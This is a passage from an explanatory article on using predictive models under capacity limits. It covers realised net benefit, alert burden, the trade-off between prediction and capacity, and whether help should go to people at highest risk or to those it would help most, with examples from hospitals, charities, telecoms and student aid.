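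Suppose the organisation choosing between Models A and B has a threshold of 10% and enough staff for 100 of the 1,000 cases. Model B flags 250. If the software shows only flags, not probabilities, staff may take the flagged cases in no particular order. They would then find about 36 events in the 100 cases they handle, because 36% of B's flagged cases have one. Model A flags only 50 cases, so staff could handle all of them and find 40 events.

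| | Cases handled | Events found | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, no limit | 250 | 90 | 160 | 0.072 |
| Model B, 100 in no order | 100 | 36 | 64 | 0.029 |
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.039 |
| Model B, 100 in order of score | 100 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 0.047 |

Model A is now the better choice, even though it leaves half of the staff's time unused. Unflagged cases picked at random aren't worth handling in that time, because only 6.3% of them have the event, which is below the threshold. If staff handle B's flagged cases in no particular order, B becomes better than A only once they can handle about 135 cases.

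The last row assumes that A and B are one model with two thresholds and that staff start with the highest probabilities. They first handle the 50 cases that A would flag, which contain 40 events. They then have time for 50 of the other 200, where the event rate is 25%, and find at least another 12 or 13 events. Showing staff the score therefore makes Model B better than Model A again, without increasing the number of cases they handle. If B is a separate model, the result depends on how well it ranks its 250 flagged cases.

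Staff should start with the highest-risk case and work down until they run out of time or the risk falls below the threshold. If error costs vary between cases, they should rank cases by expected saving instead of risk. For a bank that spends €10 on each investigation, a €2,000 payment with a 3% probability of fraud (an expected saving of €50) should come before a €40 payment with a 60% probability (€14).

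Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use the term "realised net benefit" for the net benefit that remains under such limits. It can be calculated before anyone uses the model. They distinguish an absolute limit, such as three free intensive care beds, from a relative one, where the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Conversion recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm. In the example above, suppose the organisation could borrow staff to handle B's other 150 flags, but doing so doubled the harm of each false positive among them. Net benefit would rise from 0.029 to about 0.062, compared with 0.072 if the organisation had enough staff of its own.

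Capacity is worth less when it is capped each day than when the same total can be used at any time. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation of emergency readmissions, tested on data from a UCLA hospital, in which a provider can take only the two highest-ranked patients each day. If five high-risk patients arrive on Monday and none on Tuesday, three miss out and the provider spends Tuesday on people who need less help. The simulation estimates how many readmissions the provider prevents and subtracts the provider's wages from the savings.

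### Alerts per true event

In hospitals, staff attention is often the scarce resource. Researchers call the demand on it alert burden and usually measure it in alerts per patient per day. They also report the number of alerts per true alert, which is 1 divided by the precision. That ratio is 1.25 for Model A and 2.8 for Model B.

The number of alerts for each true one can depend heavily on what the researchers count. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (*P-WIN deployment*, 2026) ran a model for three months in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Every 30 minutes it estimated each patient's risk of an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned intubation. After an alert, the system sent no more about that patient for 12 hours. There were about 25 alerts for each true one, which is the ratio a nurse answering them would experience. The figure is 8.3 if each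 admission counts only once, however many alerts it produced.

The model produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day. The unit usually had about 96 patients, so staff could expect roughly 20 alerts a day, of which fewer than one on average would be true. The model detected 73% of the 99 emergencies between 1 and 24 hours ahead, while the unit's existing rule-based tool detected 39% with 0.12 alerts per patient-day. When Tweedy and colleagues raised the model's threshold until it sent alerts at the same rate as the existing tool, it still detected 61%. This comparison is more useful for a unit that can't answer more alerts than it already does. Clinicians never saw the model's alerts during the study, so it is unknown whether they would have kept up with 20 a day.

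Another way to reduce the burden is to send alerts only for the clearest cases. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach at a hospital in Wigan, England. It compares the model's red and amber alerts with NEWS2, a vital-signs score used in hospitals across England. A NEWS2 score of 7 or more calls for an emergency response. The results cover 2,625 patients, of whom 3.3% died or went to intensive care.

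| | Precision | Recall | Alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alert | 60% | 14% | 1.7 |
| Amber alert | 45% | 20% | 2.2 |
| NEWS2 of 9 or more | 23% | 18% | 4.3 |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 16% | 38% | 6.3 |

The two middle rows give the fairer comparison, because their recall is similar. In those rows the model is about twice as precise as NEWS2, which is a large improvement. The red alert is almost four times as precise as the usual NEWS2 threshold, but it also misses many more patients.

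For every 100 deteriorations, switching from red alerts to the usual NEWS2 threshold catches roughly 24 more and adds about 190 false alarms, or about 8 for each extra true alert. The switch is worthwhile if missing a deterioration is more than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm and the hospital's team has time to answer ten times as many alerts. Joshi and colleagues suggest using the two systems together.

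They also describe the model's performance as consistent when they extended the test to September 2025, but the precision of red alerts fell to 39% over the whole period. A team that had planned for 1.7 alerts per true one would have faced 2.6. Deterioration had become somewhat rarer, and NEWS2 lost about the same proportion of its precision, from 16% to 11%, so the model kept its advantage over NEWS2.

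False alarms can also reduce capacity, because staff who see too many of them start to ignore alerts. Model B finds 90 events only if staff respond to all 250 of its flags. If false alarms led them to ignore more than 56% of those flags at random, but they still answered all of Model A's, they would find fewer events with B even if they had time for every flag.

Even a low limit on the false positive rate, the share of non-events that a model flags, can allow a lot of work. Petrides and Verbeke suggest that a rate of up to 3% should be manageable for the people who investigate card fraud. Their test data contain about 140,000 payments from a single day, of which roughly 210 are fraudulent. A 3% rate would mean about 4,200 false alarms that day, or about 20 for every fraud, even if the model caught every fraud.

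### Profit or return on a budget?

When the limit is money, a smaller campaign can earn a better return while making less profit. Petrides and Verbeke use records from an American charity that asked people for donations by post. Each letter cost $0.68, and about 5% of the people donated. Return here means net profit divided by the amount spent on postage. (The budgets in the last three rows follow from the profits and returns they report.)

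| | Net profit | Return | Postage budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail everyone | $10,560 | 0.16 | $65,530 |
| Selective model | $9,283 | 0.59 | about $15,700 |
| Model with the highest profit | $13,770 | 0.28 | about $49,200 |
| Close competitor | $13,699 | 0.38 | about $36,000 |

Mailing everyone earns $1,277 more than the selective model but requires about $50,000 more in postage, so the extra spending returns less than 3%. A charity with only $15,700 to spend should use the selective model, because spending that money on letters to random people would make a profit of only about $2,500.

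A charity with more money shouldn't choose the highest percentage return, because that would favour mailing only the few people most likely to give generously. It should keep expanding the campaign as long as the next dollar earns more than it would elsewhere. Moving from the selective model to the close competitor returns about 22% on the extra postage. Moving on to the model with the highest profit adds only $71 in profit for about $13,000, so few charities would do it.

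The most profitable model selected 69% of the donors and 75% of the non-donors for the mailing, and its AUC was 0.458, worse than guessing. It still earned the most because it accounted for how much each person might give. The donors it selected gave about 83% of the money that mailing everyone would have raised.

### More capacity or better predictions?

An organisation that can't reach everyone who needs help could hire more staff or try to improve its model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these options for programmes that try to find the people in greatest need. The target group is a share β of the population, such as the poorest 20%. The programme can screen a share α of the population, and it picks the people with the worst predicted outcomes. Its value *V* is its recall, the share of the target group that it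 screens.

The prediction-access ratio compares what the programme gains from a little more capacity with what it gains from slightly better predictions:

prediction-access ratio = [*V*(α + Δ₁, *R*²) − *V*(α, *R*²)] / [*V*(α, *R*² + Δ₂) − *V*(α, *R*²)]

*R*² is again the share of the variation that the model explains, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the sizes of the two improvements. A ratio of 2 means that the programme would find twice as many additional people by expanding capacity as by improving the model. It should then expand capacity unless doing so costs more than twice as much as improving the model.

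To calculate *V*, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that outcomes and prediction errors both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the errors are unrelated to the predictions. Then

*V* = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √*R*²) / β

Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into a cut-off on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that a person falls below both cut-offs, one for the prediction and one for the true outcome, when the correlation between them is √*R*². For a programme that wants to reach the worst-off 20%, the formula gives these results:

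| | Share screened | *R*² | Share of the target group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current programme | 20% | 0.25 | 44% |
| More capacity | 30% | 0.25 | 58% |
| Better predictions | 20% | 0.35 | 49% |

Extra capacity adds 14 percentage points and better predictions add 5.5, so the ratio is about 2.5.

Better predictions matter most when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation, so Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". At the low end, gains are large because the formula depends on the correlation. Raising *R*² from 0 to 0.01 raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.26 adds only 0.01. At the high end, the remaining mistakes involve people close to the cut-off, and a small improvement can correct many of them. This high-end gain matters only if the programme screens about as many people as it wants to reach,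 and at that level of accuracy it already finds nearly all of them.

Most real programmes lie in between. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that for small, equal improvements the ratio is at least 1 when *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the programme screens no more people than that group contains. The ratio becomes very large when capacity is tiny. If a programme can screen only 1% of the population and the target group is 10%, it can find at most a tenth of that group, however good its predictions are.

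A ratio above 1 doesn't by itself mean that a programme should add capacity, because a percentage point of capacity and a point of *R*² can cost different amounts. If ten points of capacity cost four times as much as ten points of *R*², the programme in the table should improve its model instead.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained CatBoost, a boosting method similar to XGBoost, to predict how long people would stay unemployed. The model's *R*² was 0.15, typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of the periods of unemployment lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. To reach 75% of the people at risk, an employment office would have to screen roughly 40% of jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the share at risk. The last column below is calculated from the other two and the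 15% base rate.

| Share screened | Share of those at risk found | Share at risk among the people added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 42% |
| 25% | 56% | 28% |
| 40% | about 75% | about 19% |

They also tried a single four-level decision tree, which fits on a sheet of paper. With it, the share of at-risk jobseekers found fell by 1–8%. An office could make up for this by screening more people, so it can compare the cost of those extra screenings with the cost of running the complex model.

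### When false positives do harm

The prediction-access ratio doesn't count false positives, on the assumption that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for a short conversation with a caseworker, but less so for a training course that keeps someone from looking for work. In the last row of the German table, the office screens more than four people who aren't at risk for each additional person who is.

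The assumption favours extra capacity, because screening more people adds false positives, while better predictions at the same capacity remove them. In the earlier example with a target group of 20%, extra capacity finds 28 more people in need per 1,000 but adds 72 false positives. Better predictions find 11 more people in need and remove 11 false positives. If the harm from a false positive is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a true positive, better predictions are preferable even if both options cost the same.

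The ratio also weights everyone in the target group equally. It counts how many people are found rather than how many are helped, and that difference may have mattered in the Wisconsin schools.

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, calculate the results of different designs directly from a programme's own data instead of assuming bell curves. Their "welfare surface" shows how much good the best targeting rule would do under each combination of choices, such as capacity and data collection. This method lets planners choose their own measure of success, and that choice matters a great deal.

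One example is a hypothetical cash-transfer programme in Ethiopia, based on a survey of 4,694 households. The programme predicts poverty from a short questionnaire that costs $13 per household, and gives $100 to each household it selects. It starts with questionnaires from 20% of households and pays 5%. If success means the number of poor households reached, a little more capacity to pay households does far more good than a little more questionnaire data, but also costs about eight times as much. These differences cancel out, so the programme already has the right balance between the two.

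They then used a common economic measure in which money is worth more to poorer people. At their chosen setting, a small transfer does about eight times as much good for a household with half the income of another. It now matters which poor households get the money, so the same programme should spend more on questionnaires and less on reaching additional households. Many new programmes should begin by spending mostly on data.

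The advice changes again when the size of the transfer can vary. With data collection held at 20%, planners with a small budget do more good by making large payments to a few households. As the budget grows, the better strategy switches suddenly to smaller payments to many households. This sudden switch disappears when planners can also adjust data collection.

In the 2026 study, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used a different sample of German jobseekers to examine which information is worth collecting. Most of the benefit came from records of a person's past dealings with the employment agency, and other information added little. The researchers assumed that each new group of data cost as much as expanding capacity by five percentage points. Under that assumption, the office should get the most useful data early and then expand capacity, which fits the earlier finding about the first mile.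 They chose the figure only as an illustration, and they note that organisations often don't record what their predictions cost.

### The cost of waiting

An organisation can also improve its predictions by waiting for more data. A housing agency, for example, could watch tenants' rent payments for a few months before deciding who gets help. But some tenants will lose their homes in the meantime, and they are likely to be the ones who needed help most.

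*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) studies this trade-off mathematically. Each person has a fixed probability *p* of failing in each period, for example by being evicted or dropping out of school. The organisation gets a new signal each period about everyone who remains, such as a missed payment. Its estimates of *p* become more accurate over time, but its ranking of people can get worse. This is because people with a very high *p*, who are easy to tell apart from the rest, tend to fail and leave early, and those who remain are harder to rank.

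Under some approximations, the ranking can improve from period *t* to the next only if

Var(*p*) / (1 − mean of *p*)² − (a term that shrinks like 1/√*t*) < *C*/*t*

where *C* is a constant and the variance and mean cover the people still present. The right side is the benefit of another signal, which shrinks as signals accumulate. The left side is the damage from losing high-risk people, which is greater when risks are more unequal.

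Waiting also leaves less time for help to make a difference. Suppose an agency has 20 vouchers for 100 tenants, and a voucher prevents eviction for the rest of the year. Eighty tenants have a 2% risk of eviction each month, and the other 20 have a higher risk. The agency can act now, when only half the tenants it picks would be high-risk, or wait three months and know exactly which tenants are.

| Monthly risk in the high-risk group | Evictions prevented by acting now | Evictions prevented by waiting |
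|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 12.0 | 8.8 |

With a monthly risk of 10%, waiting is slightly better. With a risk of 30%, 13 of the 20 high-risk tenants lose their homes within three months, and perfect information about the other seven can't make up for that. The agency would then do better to act now, even if it correctly picked only six high-risk tenants, compared with the four it would find by picking at random.

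Shirali and colleagues prove that when an organisation has to spend its whole budget at once, waiting longer can't help after a certain point. This point comes earlier when risks are more unequal. It also comes earlier when the budget is larger, because an organisation that can help many people has less need to rank them precisely. Even before that point, waiting isn't always worthwhile. In their model, each person's risk stays the same until they get help. If risks change quickly, an early prediction may soon be out of date, so there is more reason to wait. An organisation that can spread its budget over time can also help the most obvious cases now and keep some money for those that become clear later.

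## Should help go to those at highest risk or to those it would help most?

The programmes in the previous section tried to find the people in greatest need. Finding them does little good unless the help then changes what happens to them, and a risk score doesn't measure that. Suppose a phone company can make a special offer to customers who might leave. Three of them have these chances of leaving:

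| | Without the offer | With the offer | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 89% | 1 |
| Ben | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Chloe | 10% | 12% | −2 |

Ana has probably made up her mind. Ben is undecided. Chloe wasn't thinking about leaving until the offer prompted her to compare prices.

Now suppose the company has 100 customers like each of them. With a budget for 100 offers, it would keep one extra customer by choosing the people at highest risk, and 20 by choosing the people who respond most. Making all 300 offers would keep only 19 extra customers, because the offer drives away two customers like Chloe. With a budget for 200 offers, both methods would select everyone like Ana and Ben, so they would give the same result.

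In the notation of the first section, *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) are a customer's outcomes without and with the offer (1 for leaving, 0 for staying), and *X* is what the company knows about the customer. E[ · | *X*] means the average over customers with the same *X*. Liu and colleagues contrast two rules, which look like this when the event is harmful:

- Risk targeting: act when E[*Y*(0) | *X*] > *t*. Help goes to people who are likely to have the event if left alone.
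- Effect targeting: act when E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) | *X*] > *t*. Help goes to people whose risk it lowers by enough.

The conditional average treatment effect is the average difference between the two outcomes for people with the same *X*. Marketers call it lift or uplift. In risk targeting, the threshold *t* is a level of risk, while in effect targeting it is a reduction in risk. If keeping a customer is worth $300 and an offer costs $15, the offer pays when it lowers the chance of leaving by more than 5 percentage points, as it does only for Ben.

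### When a risk score is enough

Earlier sections assumed that the action doesn't change whether the event occurs, so their cost matrices needed only a risk. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella doesn't affect the weather, and the person already knows how it helps in the rain, so they need only a forecast. Blocking a card payment is similar, since the payment is fraudulent or legitimate whatever the bank does. Retention offers, tutoring and job training are different because they are meant to change whether the event occurs.

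Ranking people by risk also ranks them by benefit if the action prevents the same share of events at every level of risk. For example, a drug that prevents a quarter of all heart attacks lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by only 1. Risk can also be a good guide when the help nearly always works. Liu and colleagues give the example of a programme in Los Angeles that offers large cash subsidies to people whom a model predicts will become homeless. If the subsidy almost always keeps people housed, those at highest risk gain the most from it.

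The phone company's offer meets neither condition. It prevents about 1% of departures among customers like Ana and half among customers like Ben, but it increases departures among customers like Chloe by a fifth.

### Trying to keep customers

Companies have long made retention offers to the customers most likely to leave. Ascarza challenged this practice in *Retention Futility* (2018), using field data from the wireless industry. An American Marketing Association award statement (2019) summarises her argument that companies should select customers by lift, the effect an offer has on them, instead of by risk. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) reports that in her results, targeting by predicted risk did considerably worse than targeting by estimated effect.

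Customers like Chloe exist too. *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an experiment in which a company encouraged customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of the control group. The campaign may have broken their habit of staying on the same plan and drawn their attention to how they had been using the service. The data gave some support to both explanations.

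But contacting likely leavers can work. In *Target the ego or target the group*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo ran an experiment with a company that sold television, internet and telephone service to over a million households. Each month for eight months, a model identified households likely to leave, and the researchers randomly put some of them on a list for the call centre. Staff asked the households they reached about their satisfaction, and offered a cheaper package or a discount of $3 or $7 a month to those who seemed likely to leave.

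Among households that staff didn't call, 17.2% left the company. Being on the list lowered this rate by 1.9 percentage points, or 19 households in every 1,000. Staff reached only about half of the listed households and made an offer to about a third, so the company made roughly 18 offers for each additional household it kept. Calling the household's friends as well lowered departures by another 1.3 points.

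This experiment shows that risk targeting can be better than doing nothing, but it doesn't show that risk is the best way to choose whom to call, because the main comparison included only likely leavers. The friends allow a rough comparison with lower-risk customers. Their average risk score was 0.24, compared with 0.71 for the likely leavers, and calls had no significant effect on whether the friends themselves left. This result fits the case for risk targeting, but the friends' contracts also had about four months left on average, compared with one month for the likely leavers, so fewer of them were free to leave.

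A company that knows the effect of an offer also has to consider how much each customer is worth. Suppose the offer costs $15 and keeping Ben is worth only $50. The company then loses $5 on average by making him the offer (0.20 × 50 − 15). For another customer, Dev, the offer lowers the chance of leaving only from 30% to 25%, but keeping him is worth $1,000. The company gains $35 on average by making him the offer (0.05 × 1,000 − 15), so it should choose Dev even though the offer is four times as effective on Ben.

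*Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, by Lemmens and Gupta, builds this calculation into model training. The training is cost-sensitive: the penalty for an error depends on the profit that the offer would add. A mistake about Dev therefore counts for more than a mistake about a customer who brings in little money. The method ranks customers by the extra profit expected from the offer, minus its cost, and calculates how many the campaign should include. In two field experiments, it led to significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

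### Reminding students to renew their financial aid

American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, ran an experiment with over 53,000 community college students who hadn't yet renewed. A randomly chosen group got extra texts and emails, which told them, for example, where to find help and that many people finish the form within half an hour. The other students got only their college's usual emails. The extra reminders raised the share who renewed by the June priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

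Athey and colleagues used this experiment to study whom the colleges should remind if they could reach only some of the students. To estimate the effect on each kind of student, they used a method called a causal forest:

1. Draw a random sample of the students, and repeat this 3,000 times.
2. For each sample, grow a decision tree. Each split uses something known in advance, such as age or grades, and separates students for whom reminders worked well from those for whom they didn't.
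3. For a new student, find the past students who most often land in the same groups.
4. Among these similar students, take the renewal rate of those who got reminders and subtract the rate of those who didn't.

Random assignment also let Athey and colleagues test targeting rules that no college had followed. Suppose a rule selects 1,000 of 2,000 students for reminders. In the experiment, about 500 of those 1,000 happened to get reminders, and 230 of them renewed. About 500 of the other 1,000 got no reminders, and 180 of them renewed. Under the rule, about (230 + 180)/1,000 = 41% of students would have renewed. The researchers used a more refined version of this calculation and tested each rule on students whose records they hadn't used to build it.

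These are the results for 2017, when the control group was larger, if colleges had reminded only half of the students:

| Half of the students reminded | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Lowest predicted chance of renewing | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effect according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect according to a simpler model | About 75% |

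Among 10,000 students, reminding everyone would add about 640 renewals by the deadline. Reminding the half least likely to renew would add around 200, fewer than the 320 from reminding a random half.

The simpler model in the last row assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of renewing by the same number. It needs a prediction of each student's chance of renewing without a reminder, plus one estimate of how much reminders help. If the number is 1.3, which is close to the average effect in 2017, the gains are:

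| Chance of renewing without a reminder | With a reminder | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 46.4% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 92.1% | 2.1 |

The model therefore prioritizes students with an intermediate chance of renewing. Students who are very likely to renew don't need a reminder, and a text message does little for those who are very unlikely to renew. Some of these unlikely renewers had already dropped out, and reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

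The causal forest was more flexible but noisier, and the real differences between students were only about 55–80% as large as it estimated. The simpler model's lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows of the first table overlap (60–77% and 67–84%). The evidence against reminding the least likely students first is much stronger.

A college that can remind everyone should still do so, including those students, because reminders are cheap and Athey and colleagues found no sign that they put anyone off. The results matter more when a college is deciding who gets something expensive, such as an hour with an adviser, or who needs a different kind of help. The best order of priority might also depend on the kind of help, because an adviser may be able to solve problems that a text message can't.

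### Why risk can be the better guide in practice

The simpler model worked well because it relied mostly on a prediction of risk, which is much easier to estimate than an effect. A college can check a prediction against what each student went on to do, but it can estimate an effect only by comparing groups, which takes a lot of data. With 25,167 students, the estimate of the average effect in 2017 had a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.6 percentage points. The standard error for the difference in effect between two halves of the students is twice as large, so estimating that difference as precisely would take four times as many students. Many effects are also much smaller than this one. An advertising campaign might persuade only 200 or 300 people in 100,000.

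Many organisations have no experimental data. The offer may be new, or the budget may cover too few people to allow a trial. *The Amenability Framework* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2025) examines when a risk score can replace an effect estimate in these situations. It defines amenability as a person's tendency to be influenced by an action. A score ranks people correctly by effect under two conditions: it must depend only on amenability, and it must either always rise or always fall as amenability increases.

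They compare persuasion to pushing someone into a swimming pool, where a light push works only on a person standing near the edge. In their model, a person takes an action, such as buying a product, if its value to them, *U*, is above zero. An advert adds a fixed amount δ to that value, so it changes the decision only if *U* was between −δ and 0, meaning the person was already close to buying. Under standard assumptions about how *U* varies, the effect is largest for people whose chance of buying is slightly below 50%, and it shrinks as that chance rises or falls. The gains from reminders in the table above follow the same pattern.

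This leads to a simple check that needs no experiment:

- If few people take the action, the effect rises with the predicted probability as long as the highest probability is below (1 − β)/2, where β is the largest effect that the action could plausibly have on anyone. If no advert could raise a person's chance of buying by more than 4 points, the limit is 48%. An advertiser whose most likely buyer has a 10% chance can safely target the most likely buyers.
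- If most people take the action, such as staying with a phone company, the effect rises with the risk of leaving as long as everyone has more than a 50% chance of staying. The company can then target the customers at highest risk.

Ana has only a 10% chance of staying, so a company with customers like her fails the check. The company could exclude customers who are almost certain to leave and apply the check to the rest.

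The check also assumes that the offer is equally attractive to everyone, which is doubtful for retention. Discounts and loyalty rewards often appeal most to people who already like the company, so the customers at highest risk may be close to the point between staying and leaving but less influenced by the offer. Fernández-Loría and Loría think this fits the findings of *Retention Futility* and practitioners' reports that effect models help more with retention than with advertising. Their framework also requires that the action rarely does harm, so it would not have helped anyone foresee the harm from the campaign that raised departures from 6% to 10%.

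A risk score that is only loosely related to effects can still track them better than a direct estimate of those effects if the estimate is noisy enough. Fernández-Loría and Loría show this with a simplified calculation in which the score and the estimate both have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Across people, the true effects have a standard deviation of 1/λ, the risk behind the score has a standard deviation of λ, and the correlation between risk and effect is ρ. The score correlates more strongly with the true effects than the direct estimate does whenever λρ > 1.

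With λ = 2 and ρ = 0.6, the risk score has a correlation of 0.54 with the true effects, compared with 0.45 for the direct estimate. With 25 times as much data, the random errors would be about a fifth as large. The direct estimate's correlation would then rise to 0.93, but the score's would rise only to 0.60 because it would still measure risk.

Without an experiment, an organisation can't find out what ρ is, or even whether it is positive. Before the student experiment, it would have been reasonable to guess that reminders would help the least likely students most. Similarly, an American programme required unemployed people to attend employment services if a model predicted that they would claim benefits for a long time. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Black and colleagues in which the predicted length of a claim was in general unrelated to how much the services helped. Improving that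 prediction wouldn't have made the programme better at choosing people who would benefit.

### When the people in greatest need respond least

Some organisations target risk because they want to put the worst-off first, whether or not this prevents the most events. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, consider this a legitimate aim but want organisations to choose it openly. Often, organisations end up targeting risk because they adopt an available tool that measures it. Many American cities rank homeless people for housing with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which they adopted after the federal government required a formal system for setting priorities. It measures how vulnerable a person is without housing support, but doesn't estimate how much each kind of support would help.

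Effects still matter when an agency gives priority to the worst-off. Suppose a support programme has one place left. It would lower one family's risk of homelessness from 90% to 80% and another's from 40% to 25%. Effect targeting favours the family at 40%, whose risk falls by 15 points instead of 10. An agency that cares more about the worse-off family could give each point of its reduction extra weight, and it would choose that family if the weight were above 1.5. If the programme lowered that family's risk only from 90% to 89%, the weight would have to be above 15. An agency that used such a weight would give its last place to a family that gets almost nothing from it, which would do little to protect the worst-off.

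Raji and colleagues suggest that when help does little for the people who need it most, the organisation should consider changing it, for example by making it more intensive. The organisation could also offer the help to everyone or pay for more places, since targeting is only one way to improve outcomes.

The choice is harder when the action is partly a burden. Cook County, Illinois, used a chart that recommended supervised release, which in that county means electronic monitoring, for defendants with high risk scores. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision did somewhat more to prevent missed court dates among higher-risk defendants, which supports using the chart. But the average effect was larger for white defendants than for Black or Hispanic ones. A chart based on risk can therefore recommend monitoring for people on whom it has little effect, and these people may more often be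 Black or Hispanic. Liu and colleagues don't think their estimates are strong enough to settle the policy. They argue that officials who believe high-risk people deserve closer supervision should defend this on moral grounds and not assume that it is efficient.

### How a harmful policy can raise the AUC

Confusing risk with effect can also do harm that the usual checks of a model don't reveal. In the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a medical centre stopped treating patients with a poor outlook, although those patients benefited from treatment. The model could still pass the usual checks, as an example with invented numbers shows.

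Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and the centre used to treat them all. In the slow group, 60% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. A model trained on the centre's records predicts survival of 60% for the slow group and 40% for the fast group. The centre decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

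Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model separates patients into two groups, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow tumours, and specificity is the share of deaths that were among patients with fast tumours. Under the old policy, both are 60 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, sensitivity is 60 out of 80 and specificity is 80 out of 120, so the AUC is 0.71.

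| Policy | Patients treated | Six-month survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 200 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat those with the best outlook | 100 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Treat those who benefit | 100 | 100 | 0.60 |

The model's AUC improves because the new policy causes 20 more deaths in the group that already had the worse outlook, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Treating only the fast group would have spared 100 patients the side effects without any additional deaths, but the AUC wouldn't have changed.

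At first, a calibration plot would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% now survive. But the centre might assume that the model was out of date and retrain it on recent patients, as experts often recommend. The new version would predict 20% survival for the fast group and 60% for the other. It would be perfectly calibrated, have an AUC of 0.71 and lead to the same treatment decisions. Neither calibration nor AUC would reveal the harm, because the new model would have been trained on data that already included it.

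Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Harmful policies could raise the AUC without extreme treatment effects, and even when the treatment was beneficial on average. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations don't show how often such policies occur in hospitals, but doctors do use predicted outcomes to make treatment decisions. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to help them avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

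A good policy can also lower the AUC. Suppose that, without a preventive drug, 1,000 people have a 20% risk of a heart attack and another 1,000 have a 5% risk. If a clinic gives the drug to the high-risk group and halves their risk, it prevents 100 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.59 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A clinic that judged its risk model by AUC might then withdraw the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention this effect as a possible explanation for results such as the low AUC of Epic's sepsis model, but they offer no evidence that it occurred there.

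In simple cases, analysts can work out afterwards whether a policy did harm. The radiotherapy centre withdrew treatment only from patients with fast-growing tumours. If the AUC then rises, the gap between the groups has widened, so the patients who lost treatment must be doing worse. This holds only if the centre previously treated everyone alike and the mix of patients has stayed the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the method for finding past harm, not for approving new models.

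### What it takes to estimate an effect

The radiotherapy centre couldn't have avoided its mistake by studying its own records more carefully. It had treated everyone, so the records contained no information about what happens without treatment. Liu and colleagues list the conditions under which past records can reveal an effect:

- Some people of every kind got the help and some didn't.
- Among people with the same recorded data, whether someone got help was unrelated to how they would have done with or without it. This fails if, for example, a judge decides partly on a defendant's manner, which nobody writes down.
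- Helping one person doesn't affect the outcomes of others. This failed in the telecom experiment, where calls to a household's friends made the household itself more likely to stay. Godinho de Matos and colleagues had expected this and assigned whole groups of connected households together.

A randomised experiment satisfies the second condition, which analysts can't fully check in ordinary records. To compare targeting rules, the organisation has to include people at every level of risk in the experiment. It should record their characteristics before they get help, and include enough people to build a rule with some of them and test it on the rest. Most trials are only large enough to estimate an average effect. Athey and colleagues name this as a limitation of the student experiment, even though it had tens of thousands of participants.

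If the outcome is rare or takes years to appear, Fernández-Loría and Loría suggest measuring the effect on something that happens sooner or more often, such as visits to a shop's website instead of purchases. This can rank people well even if it gets the size of the effect on purchases wrong, as long as the same people respond most on both measures.

Developers can also predict two risks for each person, one with the help and one without. A single prediction based on past records mixes people who got help with people who didn't, so it becomes inaccurate when the amount of help changes. Liu and colleagues cite the term "zombie predictions" for risk scores that are too high because they are based on data from before reforms, such as text reminders of court dates or changes to bail, reduced the risk. Separate predictions for each option stay useful after such a change, and the difference between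 them estimates the effect of the help. These predictions depend on the same conditions as any other estimate of an effect.

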